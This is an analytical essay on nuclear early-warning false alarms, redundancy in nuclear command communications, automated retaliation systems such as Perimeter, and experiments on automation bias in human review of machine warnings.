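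A second radar would also have detected the rocket but would not have shown its purpose. Weeks earlier, Norway had notified Russia of the launch by letter. That notice should have prevented the alarm, but it never reached the radar crew.

Longer radar tracking helped by showing that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Russia's satellites could not confirm or rule out a submarine launch, because they were built to watch the missile fields in the United States. But the physicist Geoffrey Forden has argued that they could still reassure Russian leaders by showing that no larger attack had begun.

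In a 1997 *Scientific American* article, Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote that senior officers recognised the rocket as harmless after about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for a response. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to military commanders, for the first time. Some writers therefore call the incident the closest Russia has come to launching its weapons by mistake.

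Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms-control negotiator, disputed that view in *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?* (1997). He thought the Russian system had handled an ambiguous warning largely as intended. Yeltsin's statement is weak evidence on the question because he made it during an unpopular war in Chechnya, when he had reason to appear in command. Opening a communications link is also very different from considering a launch. Relations with the United States were fairly good at the time, so Russian officers had little reason to expect an attack.

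### Working checks or good luck

Brown concluded from the November 1979 alarm that the system had worked as designed and that people could override the computers' mistakes. Hart and Goldwater reached much the same conclusion about June 1980. They wrote that, in a real sense, "the total system worked properly", because people correctly evaluated the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction.

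GAO was less reassured, telling Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two assessments differ partly because they used different standards. The checks prevented a nuclear launch, but they did not stop SAC crews from starting their engines on 3 and 6 June. Hart and Goldwater considered this a prudent precaution because the bombers needed every available minute to escape. It would have been riskier if Soviet intelligence had seen American bombers preparing to take off and treated that as a warning. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

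Scott Sagan argued that the outcome also depended on luck. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his case, a false alarm might have had worse consequences if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. He also thought that defence officials learned too little because they blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes instead of the system's design. Blair worried that American war plans had come to include launching while an attack was still in progress, which weakened the older safeguard of waiting for firm confirmation.

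The official counts can be used to estimate how unlikely the first of Sagan's coincidences was. About 12 routine conferences took place each day in the first half of 1980. If they occurred at random, the chance that one would begin during the 33 minutes of the 3 June alarm was about 24%. Many routine conferences concerned changes to the sensors or launches that clearly posed no threat, and would have confused nobody. Conferences about possible threats were much rarer, and the chance of one beginning in the same 33 minutes was about 0.9%. So it took some luck for the sensors to detect nothing at all during the alarm, but not much for them to detect nothing that looked like an attack.

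The claim that politics were calm fits the 1995 alarm, but it fits those of June 1980 and September 1983 less well. Relations were poor in June 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and September 1983 was one of the tensest months of the later Cold War. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that year. Still, none of the four alarms occurred during a direct confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, when officers on both sides had reason to think an attack might come within hours.

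The American alarms are stronger evidence that the checks worked. Direct links to the sensors exposed both errors and would have done so whoever was on duty. The Soviet alarm is stronger evidence for the role of luck. Petrov's best argument was that five missiles were too few for a real attack, and he could not have made it if the sunlight had produced a few hundred detections. He also said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders, and that another officer might have passed on the alarm.

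Even with better sensors, recognizing a false alarm might depend just as much on luck. Podvig argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) that repairing Russia's early-warning system could make its operators more willing to believe a false alarm. Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because he knew the system's faults. An officer whose system had worked perfectly for ten years would have less reason to hesitate.

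### What four successes can establish

If the four alarms were independent trials, and the checks had the same chance *p* of failing to stop a launch in each, then the chance of four successes is (1 − *p*)⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 53%. Four successes are therefore too few to exclude a failure rate of one in two at the usual 95% confidence level. Almost everyone believes the true rate is lower, but the reasons come from knowledge of how the checks work, with very little added by the four successes.

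Including minor alarms does not lower the upper bound on mistaken launches per year, because it lowers the bound for each alarm and raises the number of alarms by the same factor. There were 147 conferences about possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, and none led to a launch, so the upper bound on failure per conference is about 2%. At about 98 conferences a year, a 2% failure rate would still mean about two mistaken launches a year.

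The length of the record matters more. If something has not happened in *N* years, and its yearly rate has stayed constant, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/*N*. Missile-warning radars have operated since 1960, and 66 years without a launch on false warning give an upper bound of about 4.5% a year. At that rate, at least one such launch would be very likely over an 80-year lifetime. The record is also compatible with a rate close to zero.

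Even these bounds rest on assumptions that the evidence doesn't justify. The four alarms involved three warning systems, and engineers changed the American one between November 1979 and June 1980, so a single failure rate may not describe them. The alarms were also not all independent, because the false displays of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 came from the same faulty equipment.

Selection bias is a deeper problem. Historians can study these alarms only because they did not end in nuclear war. If half of all serious false alarms led to a war that destroyed the archives and everyone who might have read them, any historian still at work would find a perfect record. A mistaken launch would not necessarily kill all historians, so a clean record is still some evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence than four successful tests of a fire alarm.

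Secrecy has left the public record of false alarms incomplete. The United States kept the alarm of 28 May 1980 secret for decades, and Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, as did the details of the October 1979 incident in 2022. No other nuclear-armed state seems to have released yearly counts comparable to NORAD's. The true failure rate is probably lower than the known cases suggest if the missing alarms were ones that officers dismissed within seconds, but it could be higher if governments have been quicker to hide alarms that nearly went wrong.

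### Borning's analysis and two models of the risk

Because the record is so limited, some researchers have tried to estimate the risk from its components. The computer scientist Alan Borning took a qualitative approach in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). He reviewed the NORAD alarms and failures in other large computer systems, and asked whether computers could be reliable enough for a government to launch missiles on warning alone.

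Borning thought nobody could show that redundant checks would be adequate in a nuclear crisis. Spare equipment does not correct design mistakes, as the Ariane 5 rocket failure later showed, and engineers usually find such mistakes by using a system under realistic conditions. Nobody can test a warning system in a real nuclear crisis, when both sides' forces would be on alert and each side's precautions would trigger warnings on the other. He therefore argued against policies that depend on computers working correctly the first time such a crisis occurs.

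The software trap of June 1980 supports his argument, because it missed the very error that engineers had seen three days earlier and wanted it to catch. The argument is weaker against a policy in which people wait for several independent sensors, because a computer error alone would not be enough to cause a launch.

In *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott modeled false alarms as random arrivals, using NORAD's figures for their frequency, and compared the time needed to resolve an alarm with the time available for a decision. The danger comes from an alarm that is still unresolved when the decision is due, especially if a second false alarm seems to confirm it. They concluded that the risk would rise sharply in a prolonged crisis and as missiles with shorter flight times came into service.

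A simplified calculation shows why such a model is so sensitive to conditions in a crisis. If each of the 255 conferences about possible threats in 1983 involved an alarm that stayed unresolved for five minutes, officers would face about 0.6 overlaps a year, or 0.05 a month, in which a new alarm began before they had resolved the last. If a crisis made alarms four times as frequent and each took ten minutes to resolve, the expected number of overlaps would rise to about 1.6 a month, more than 30 times as many, because it depends on the square of the alarm rate.

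Most overlaps would be harmless, because officers would dismiss two reports that clearly concerned different places. The calculation also assumes that alarms are independent, which is optimistic if one fault can produce several. The results therefore depend mainly on how fast alarms would arrive in a crisis, how long officers would take to resolve them, and what they would accept as confirmation, none of which the yearly counts measure.

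Barrett and colleagues extended this approach in 2013. Their model follows a false alarm through the levels of American conference, or a comparable Russian process, to a decision to launch. It uses past alarms to estimate the early steps and the history of Soviet-American relations to estimate how often crises occur. The estimated risk of an accidental war between the United States and Russia is on the order of 1% a year, but the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The estimate depends heavily on whether leaders would ever launch in response to a false alarm in calm times, or only during a crisis.

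That range is unavoidably wide because the last steps have never happened. The United States held four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about 2.7 a year. The yearly risk would be about 0.3% if leaders would mistakenly launch after one in 1,000 alarms that led to such a conference, and about 2.7% if they would after one in 100. The chance of seeing four such alarms without a launch is 99.6% at the lower rate and 96% at the higher one, so the record gives little basis for choosing between two estimates that differ tenfold.

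## How redundancy works in nuclear communication

Nuclear forces must receive a valid order even after an attack has destroyed much of their network, and they must never act on a false or unauthorised one. Americans call this the "always/never rule". *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, uses "positive control" to mean that forces can always use the weapons as ordered, and "negative control" to mean that they can never use them without the president's authorisation. Parallel communication paths support positive control, while codes and two-person rules support negative control.

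### Paths, codes and keys

Suppose a headquarters sends launch orders to a base over paths that fail independently. In this example, which uses invented figures, each path has a 90% chance of delivering a real order and a 0.1% chance per year that a fault or an intruder will make it deliver a false order that looks real.

| When the base obeys | Chance of obeying a real order | Yearly chance of obeying a false order |
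|---|---|---|
| The order arrives on its only path | 90% | 0.1% |
| It arrives on either of two paths | 99% | 0.2% |
| It arrives on any of four paths | 99.99% | 0.4% |
| It arrives on at least two of four paths | 99.6% | Under 0.0006% |
| It arrives on any of four paths with a valid six-letter code | 99.99% | About 1 in 77 billion |

Without a code, each new path is another way for a false order to arrive. Going from one path to four makes the base a thousand times less likely to miss a real order, but four times as likely to obey a false one. Requiring two paths to agree corrects this, but makes the base more likely to miss a real order after an attack. If damage cuts each path's chance of delivery to 30%, the base gets the order 76% of the time if it accepts any one of four paths, but only 35% if it needs two. With a code, the base can act on an order that arrives by only one path.

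The last row of the table is too optimistic because it assumes that a false order carries a random code. Someone who steals the right code can use it on every path, and an intruder could record a genuine order and resend it unless each code expires after one use. Codes also cannot correct an error made before they are attached. If NORAD's equipment had attached codes to its messages in June 1980 after the faulty chip altered them, the false missile counts would have carried valid codes. Finally, codes add a cause of missed orders that all the paths share. If the base holds an outdated code sheet on 1% of days, it will reject about 1% of real orders no matter how many paths deliver them.

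Two-person rules protect against a single insider. In a launch centre for Minuteman, the American land-based missile, two officers check an order against sealed codes and turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Published accounts say that the missiles normally wait for commands from two separate centres. If only one centre sends a command, a timer starts, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre cancels the command. This exception lets the only surviving centre carry out an order, but it also lets one centre's command take effect without confirmation from a second.

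Some weapons also have permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming them without a code. According to Hays, worries about control during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 prompted or sped up their deployment. He also cites the US defence authorisation act for 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities.

### Rules that choose a route

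A simple routing program could use four rules:

- Rule 1: send a test message over every link every ten seconds.
- Rule 2: if three tests in a row get no answer, mark the link as down.
- Rule 3: send each message over the first link on the list that is not down.
- Rule 4: if every link to a site is down, report "contact lost".

These rules check only whether tests get answers, so a link that returns short tests but garbles long messages stays in use. "Contact lost" could mean that an enemy has destroyed the site, that a trawler has cut a cable, or that the equipment sending the tests has broken. For a short launch order, the sender can avoid Rule 3 by sending it over every link at once. Choosing a route matters more for large flows of sensor data, which may not fit on the slower links.

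Hruby and Miller expect that AI will eventually monitor the network continuously, pick the best route for messages and set up new routes as needed. They think this would probably make nuclear war less likely. Nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share communication systems, so a conventional attack could damage nuclear links by accident, and American and Russian doctrine both allow a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure. A network that recovered quickly might give leaders less reason to escalate.

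That is plausible, though Hruby and Miller do not test it, and they advise learning from less dangerous military networks first. Automatic rerouting also creates two problems for redundancy. Every path depends on the same routing software, and continual automatic repairs can hide how few separate routes remain. If floods close two routes and the software moves their traffic to a third, messages still arrive, and operators may not notice that one more fault would stop them all. To prevent this, the knowledge base would need an accurate record of where every cable and relay is, including those that the armed forces lease from telephone companies.

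### One relay point in Colorado, 1961

At about 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a signal board at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska indicated a problem with the missile-warning radars. Officers tried to call the air-defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found the lines dead. Duplicate and even triplicate circuits made this impossible in theory, according to *4-Minute Nightmare*, a report for the *Washington Star* (Fryklund, 1962). SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, ordered all alert bombers to their runways. Contact returned after just over four minutes. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and 12½ minutes after Power's order, half its bomber force was ready to take off.

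The Pentagon told Fryklund that the backup lines "all ran together at one point", where the trouble had occurred. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS*, by Ray, helps explain why the failure looked like an attack. Data from Thule reached Colorado Springs by two routes. One used a submarine cable and then crossed the United States through New York, Georgia and Texas, while the other used radio to Baffin Island and went on through Labrador. The station at Clear, Alaska, had one route through western Canada and Montana and another through California. All four routes ended in Colorado Springs, where a computer supplied SAC's display in Nebraska. One break between Colorado Springs and Nebraska could therefore cut SAC off from the radars and the air-defence headquarters at the same time.

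Later writers disagree about the cause of the failure. Mental Floss attributes it to an overheated motor at a relay station, Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* to a telephone company's switch, and Disaster-Wise (2014) to a technician's mistake at a microwave relay near Colorado Springs. All three place the fault in Colorado, which fits Fryklund's account, but none is a first-hand source and the Pentagon kept the exact cause secret. Later accounts should also be read with care on other details, since Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* includes Fylingdales in England among the stations SAC lost contact with, although Fylingdales began operating only in September 1963.

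The supposed redundancy made the silence more alarming. Suppose that each of three lines fails on 1% of days, that the chance of an attack on a tense day is 1 in 100,000, and that an attack would certainly cut all three. If the lines fail independently, all three will fail by accident on only one day in a million, so the chance of an attack when all three are dead is 91%. If they share a relay that fails on one day in 1,000, that chance is only about 1%. An officer who wrongly believes that the lines are separate would be reasoning correctly from a false premise, and the more redundant the design appeared, the more confident the officer would be that an attack had occurred.

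Redundant lines have failed together in other networks too. In December 1986, a single cut cable disconnected New England from the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, because all seven of the region's trunk lines ran through it.

### Fifty missiles in Wyoming, 2010

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. Five launch centres shared responsibility for the missiles, and any of them could monitor all 50. The centres took turns querying the missiles over a common network.

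The journalist Marc Ambinder reported in *The Atlantic* that one centre's computer had begun sending signals out of turn. The signals disrupted the other centres' queries, and more and more missiles returned error codes. Crews eventually took all five centres offline, then restarted every centre except the suspect one. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later attributed the fault to an improperly installed circuit card.

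The faulty computer kept transmitting, which engineers call a "babbling idiot" failure. If it had stopped, the other four centres would have carried on. Spare equipment protects against a component that stops transmitting, but a faulty one that keeps transmitting can block every healthy component on the same network unless something cuts it off.

Officials said the president could still have launched the missiles, because an airborne command post can send them orders by radio. If so, the backup preserved positive control. Negative control is more doubtful. Blair pointed out that crews could not have seen whether someone else was trying to launch the missiles, and a second path for launch orders does not replace the crews' ability to notice and cancel a false order.

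### The Hawaii missile alert, 2018

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency told people across the state, by phone and broadcast, that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The alert system is for civilians and is not part of NC3, but it has to meet the same two requirements, and officials documented its failure in unusual detail.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American alert systems, traced the error to an unannounced exercise at a change of shift. A supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill". One officer said afterwards that he had believed the attack was real. He selected the live alert from a menu and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt.

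That question, like a second press of the release button on a missile report, could catch an accidental press but not a sincere belief that the threat was real. The software also used the same prompt for tests and real alerts, and the agency did not require a second officer's approval. State investigators found that others in the room had understood it was an exercise, so a second approval would very probably have stopped the alert.

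The agency learned from the military within about three minutes that no missile was coming. Two minutes later it cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmissions but sent nothing to the people who had already received it. The correction reached phones 38 minutes after the warning. The FCC found that the agency had never planned for a false alert, so staff had no correction ready and had to work out which kind of message they could send. The agency now keeps a correction ready and requires two officers to approve every alert and test.

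### Silence as evidence of attack

Any rule about communication must specify what to do when no message arrives. In 1961, American bombers would turn back by default, so a failed link would have stopped an attack. According to Fryklund, if General Power had sent them towards their targets, they would have returned to base unless they received a further order, and officials would have had at least two hours to investigate.

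By contrast, Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in the 1980s, used a loss of communication as one condition for passing on launch authority. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a system that someone first had to switch on. It then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detected an explosion and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. Valeriy Yarynich, the former missile officer who also described Signal-A, gave a similar account, in which the bunker crew would launch special rockets that broadcast orders to the surviving forces.

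*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a War on the Rocks article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, gives a simpler version in which loss of contact leads to the launch of those rockets, with no mention of the sensors or the crew. The fuller version is more credible because part of it comes from someone who worked on the system, and Hruby and Miller also report that Perimeter is widely believed to need human authorisation. But outsiders cannot confirm which rules Russia uses today.

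Three conditions are safer than one only if they do not share a cause. These are hypothetical examples, since nobody has published how the system combines its readings:

| Event | Signs of an explosion | Contact with leaders | What might expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large meteor explodes over a command centre | Pressure and shaking | Lost if the blast cuts the links | No radiation |
| A relay carrying sensor data and leadership calls fails | Present if the program counts silent sensors as destroyed | Lost | Sensors on another network |
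| Simulated attack data enter the live system | All of them | Lost, if the simulation includes it | Direct calls to the sensor sites |
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident at a command centre | All of them, correctly | Lost | Nothing in the sensor readings |

The remaining condition, switching the system on, is not independent either. Leaders would be most likely to do it in a crisis, perhaps because of a false alarm. The bunker crew would also have to decide while unable to telephone anyone who knew more.

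Perimeter may have reduced the risk from false warnings while adding a risk of its own. Leaders who trust a system to retaliate after their deaths, like those with missiles safe on submarines, can wait for radar confirmation or even for the first explosion before acting. Whether Perimeter lowered the overall risk depends on how often leaders would have switched it on and how carefully the crew would have judged the evidence, and no record exists for estimating either.

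Lowther and McGiffin want the United States to build a comparable system. In peacetime, a president would choose responses to various attack scenarios. In automatic mode, the system would match a detected attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response chosen for it. Each detection function would use several algorithms of different design, and a person would review any disagreement between them. That would probably catch many programming errors, but if algorithms using the same infrared data all made the same mistake, there would be no disagreement to trigger a human review.

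### Whether automation makes threats more believable

A government might accept such risks because an automatic threat is harder to dismiss as a bluff. It removes the chance that a leader will hesitate to start a nuclear war, and the computer will pause only if someone has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain.

Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. At first the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version that explicitly threatened nuclear use and either left the decision to President Putin or gave it to an AI system that would launch if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they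 would support ignoring it.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
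| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% and 38.5%) | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

The second experiment was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The politicians saw both nuclear threats, in random order. The results are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down but didn't make them think an attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found backing down easier to justify to voters.

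Members of the public also thought an accidental launch more likely with automation, by about 13 percentage points in the first experiment. The politicians saw no significant difference. That is worrying if they would have to judge such a system, though they may have been confident that a government would test it thoroughly first.

The experiments measure what people believe about a threat, not how safe the system is. They also gave automation a considerable advantage, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO that secret software would do what Putin claimed. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems, but they think some governments may be tempted to.

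### The two generals problem

A result in computer science shows that adding confirmations cannot remove all uncertainty over an unreliable link. In the standard example, two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy in the valley may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn" but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, and now needs to know that the confirmation arrived. The first confirms the confirmation, and so on without end.

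No fixed number of messages solves this. Suppose that some plan guaranteed a joint attack when every message arrived and never let one general attack alone, and take the plan with the fewest messages. The last messenger might not get through. The general who sent him cannot tell, so he attacks either way. The other general must then also attack either way, or the sender could attack alone. The generals could therefore leave out the last message and have a shorter plan, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

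The proof rules out certainty but allows high confidence. If each of ten messengers carrying the same order has a 10% chance of capture, and the captures are independent, the chance that all ten are captured is one in ten billion. But one ambush could catch all ten, just as jamming or a cut cable could stop every repeat of a message.

A launch order can work even if headquarters never knows whether it arrived. Headquarters can repeat an order to a submarine many times without requiring a reply, which could reveal the submarine's position. The problem is harder when two governments each promise to stand down their forces only if the other does. Neither can be sure that the other has received the last confirmation, so each has to decide what to do if it hears nothing. It is safer to plan for forces to stay on the ground, rather than take off, when a message is missed.

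### Hotlines and launch notices

The Soviet Union and the United States set up a hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It carried text, not speech, to give each side time to translate and think. The main route was a cable through London and Scandinavia, and the backup was a radio link through Tangier.

A hotline can supply information that no sensor measures, such as the purpose of a launch. But a government that had launched a surprise attack would also claim it was an accident, so the recipient should give more weight to details it can check, such as where the missile will land and whether any others are in the air. If the missile came from a nearby submarine, translating and discussing the message could easily use up the few minutes before it hit.

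A hotline also helps only if someone uses it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not immediately told it about the launch, and India publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later. A 2005 agreement requires both countries to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but it does not cover cruise missiles, and no agreement can give advance notice of an accident.

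Advance notices work better for planned launches, because they arrive before anyone is under pressure. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of tests of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, including the launch and impact areas. They exchange the notices through risk reduction centres they agreed to set up in 1987. Hays writes that many such mechanisms had withered by the 2000s, but when Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

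A warning system could store a launch notice as a fact in its knowledge base. If a rocket rises from the announced place at the announced time and flies in the announced direction, a rule could record "notified launch" and lower the priority of the alert. The rule should not delete the alert, because an attacker could announce a test as cover. It should apply to only one rocket per notice, so a second launch from the same area still raises a full alarm.

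The Norwegian notice of 1995 failed because it never reached the radar crew. A better procedure would require the crew's own command to acknowledge each notice, and the launching country to postpone the launch if no acknowledgement came. The two generals problem would do little harm here, because if the acknowledgement got lost, the crew would expect a rocket that did not appear and the scientists would wait for another day.

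## Whether human review is an independent check

A human reviewer adds protection only with information, time and authority that the machine's output does not determine. For example, a radar officer may have a launch notice that is missing from the software's data. If the software reports a missile, the officer can compare the report with the notice and object. An officer who sees only the software's verdict can do little more than repeat it.

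### The American and Russian procedures

The two review procedures that Hruby and Miller describe differ on all three points.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Analysts compare the satellite detection with radar data and check the calculated path and target | Published accounts do not say what the duty officer can see besides the automatic warning |
| Time | Review comes before the leaders hear anything, so it uses up some of their time | Leaders get the warning at once, and any objection follows |
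| Authority | Analysts can stop a warning they think is false | The officer can argue that the warning should go no further |

The American analysts can check infrared data against radar data, which is useful because the two kinds of sensor seldom make the same mistake. But they can do this only if they see the data separately. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers found that missile warnings were false by comparing NORAD's data with direct reports from the sensors. They could not have made that comparison if software had merged all the data into one verdict before anyone saw it.

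Letting a reviewer withhold warnings spares leaders some false alarms but risks hiding a real attack. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of false warnings and 2% of real ones. Under the American procedure, leaders would receive only a tenth of the false warnings but would never hear of 2% of real attacks. Under the Russian procedure, they would receive every warning, with an objection attached to 90% of the false ones and 2% of the real ones. A Russian officer's mistake therefore cannot hide an attack, but when the officer objects, a leader has only minutes to decide whether to trust the officer or the system. Leaders might also mistake the officer's report of the system's warning for a second detection.

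Some American commanders have wanted to move in the Russian direction. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that people should be "on the loop" for missile detection, supervising the machine, rather than "in the loop", approving its results. He wanted to gain speed. Under this arrangement, a warning would go ahead unless someone intervened, so a reviewer who hesitated would in effect approve it.

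### Following the aid against the gauges

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call it the downside of keeping a human in the loop. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier made some of the clearest measurements of it in simulated cockpits.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

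| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid helped overall, but the students improved very little on its accuracy. The aid alone would have been right 88 times out of 100, and a student using it was right 88.67 times on average. On average, a student corrected 5.64 of the aid's 12 errors but got 4.97 of its 88 correct announcements wrong. Human review with similar results could be worthwhile in missile warning if the errors people caught were much more dangerous than the ones they introduced.

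The students on average thought the aid was about 82% accurate, when it was 94% accurate, so overconfidence in it does not explain the result. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. Telling reviewers that a machine is fallible may therefore achieve little if they still think the machine is responsible for watching for errors.

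### Two people at the same display

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the display and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The pairs did no better than the individuals. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. Two independent monitors who each missed 31% of events would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected so large an improvement. Both members of a pair saw the same display and heard the same advice, and each could leave the checking to the other, as the two fighter pilots did over Iraq in 1994.

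The experiment also tested some simple remedies. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Training that explained the two typical errors and how to avoid them did help. Participants who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. It did not reduce the number of events they missed. When the aid fails to announce an event, people have no instruction to check and nothing else prompts them to look.

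Professional pilots made the same kinds of error as student volunteers, who have little at stake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may just have been more careful people. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing cues that had not been there. A crew could therefore sincerely report after a false alarm that they had confirmed the warning, even if nothing on their other instruments supported it.

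### Identifying an aircraft with advice

More recently, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds per picture and judged each one before receiving advice. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then made a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

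People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be right, but these figures include changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so they measure how willing people were to take advice, not how often they made errors. Participants had also averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

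Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public (14% against 23% in the paper's tables, 6.5% against 11.6% in its text). They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested. The public was about equally likely to change an answer in either case.

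Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have made the cadets better judges of when to trust a machine. But the cadets had scored 77% in practice and the public 52%, so the cadets may have changed fewer answers because more of their answers were right. The cadets also took part three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture themselves, the public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 9% of the time. That figure appears to include rounds in which the advice was right. Since about half the advice was wrong, the rate for wrong advice was probably nearer 18%. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions far more often, 65% of the time. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that participants in the newer studies had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's.

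### What frequent false alarms teach

Doctors often do the opposite and override computer warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, a hospital computer may warn of an allergy, an interaction or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor can usually override the warning with a click. Poly and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) combined studies of drug-interaction alerts and put the average at about 90%.

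Many of these overrides are sensible, and some of the rules behind the alerts malfunction. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, between 29% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. Nanji and colleagues (2018) examined overrides for hospital inpatients and judged about 60% appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. Doctors were right in 98% of their overrides of duplicate-drug warnings but in only about 2% of their overrides of advice to change a drug because of poor kidney function, even though the two kinds of alert often appeared on the same screen.

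An experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) helps explain the habit. Participants worked on another task while responding to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. This could also explain why Skitka's students obeyed their aid, which was nearly always right, while doctors click past drug alerts, most of which are of little use.

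This kind of matching would be disastrous in nuclear warning. In the earlier example of two independent channels, only 0.9% of peacetime alarms were real. An officer who acted on 0.9% of alarms, chosen without regard to the evidence, would ignore more than 99% of attacks.

American duty officers had many opportunities to learn to dismiss alarms. In the 18 months to June 1980 they held thousands of conferences, and no attack followed any of them. An officer who called every alarm harmless without looking at the data would have been right every time, but would have said the same during an attack. A reviewer's agreement or objection is informative only if different evidence would have changed it.

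False alarms and misses also damage different kinds of trust. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and assuming that all is well when there is no alarm "reliance". *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), an experiment in which 68 people monitored drones for collisions, starts from earlier findings that the two types of error affect these behaviours unequally. Researchers do not yet know whether false alarms do more damage because people notice them more or because people trust the machine less afterwards.

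### Too few alarms to learn from

The most serious warnings are too rare for officers to learn much from them. There were four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months. If five crews had shared the shifts equally, the average officer would have been on duty for fewer than one. An officer with so little experience may recognize a harmless satellite detection but not know how a convincing false attack differs from a real one.

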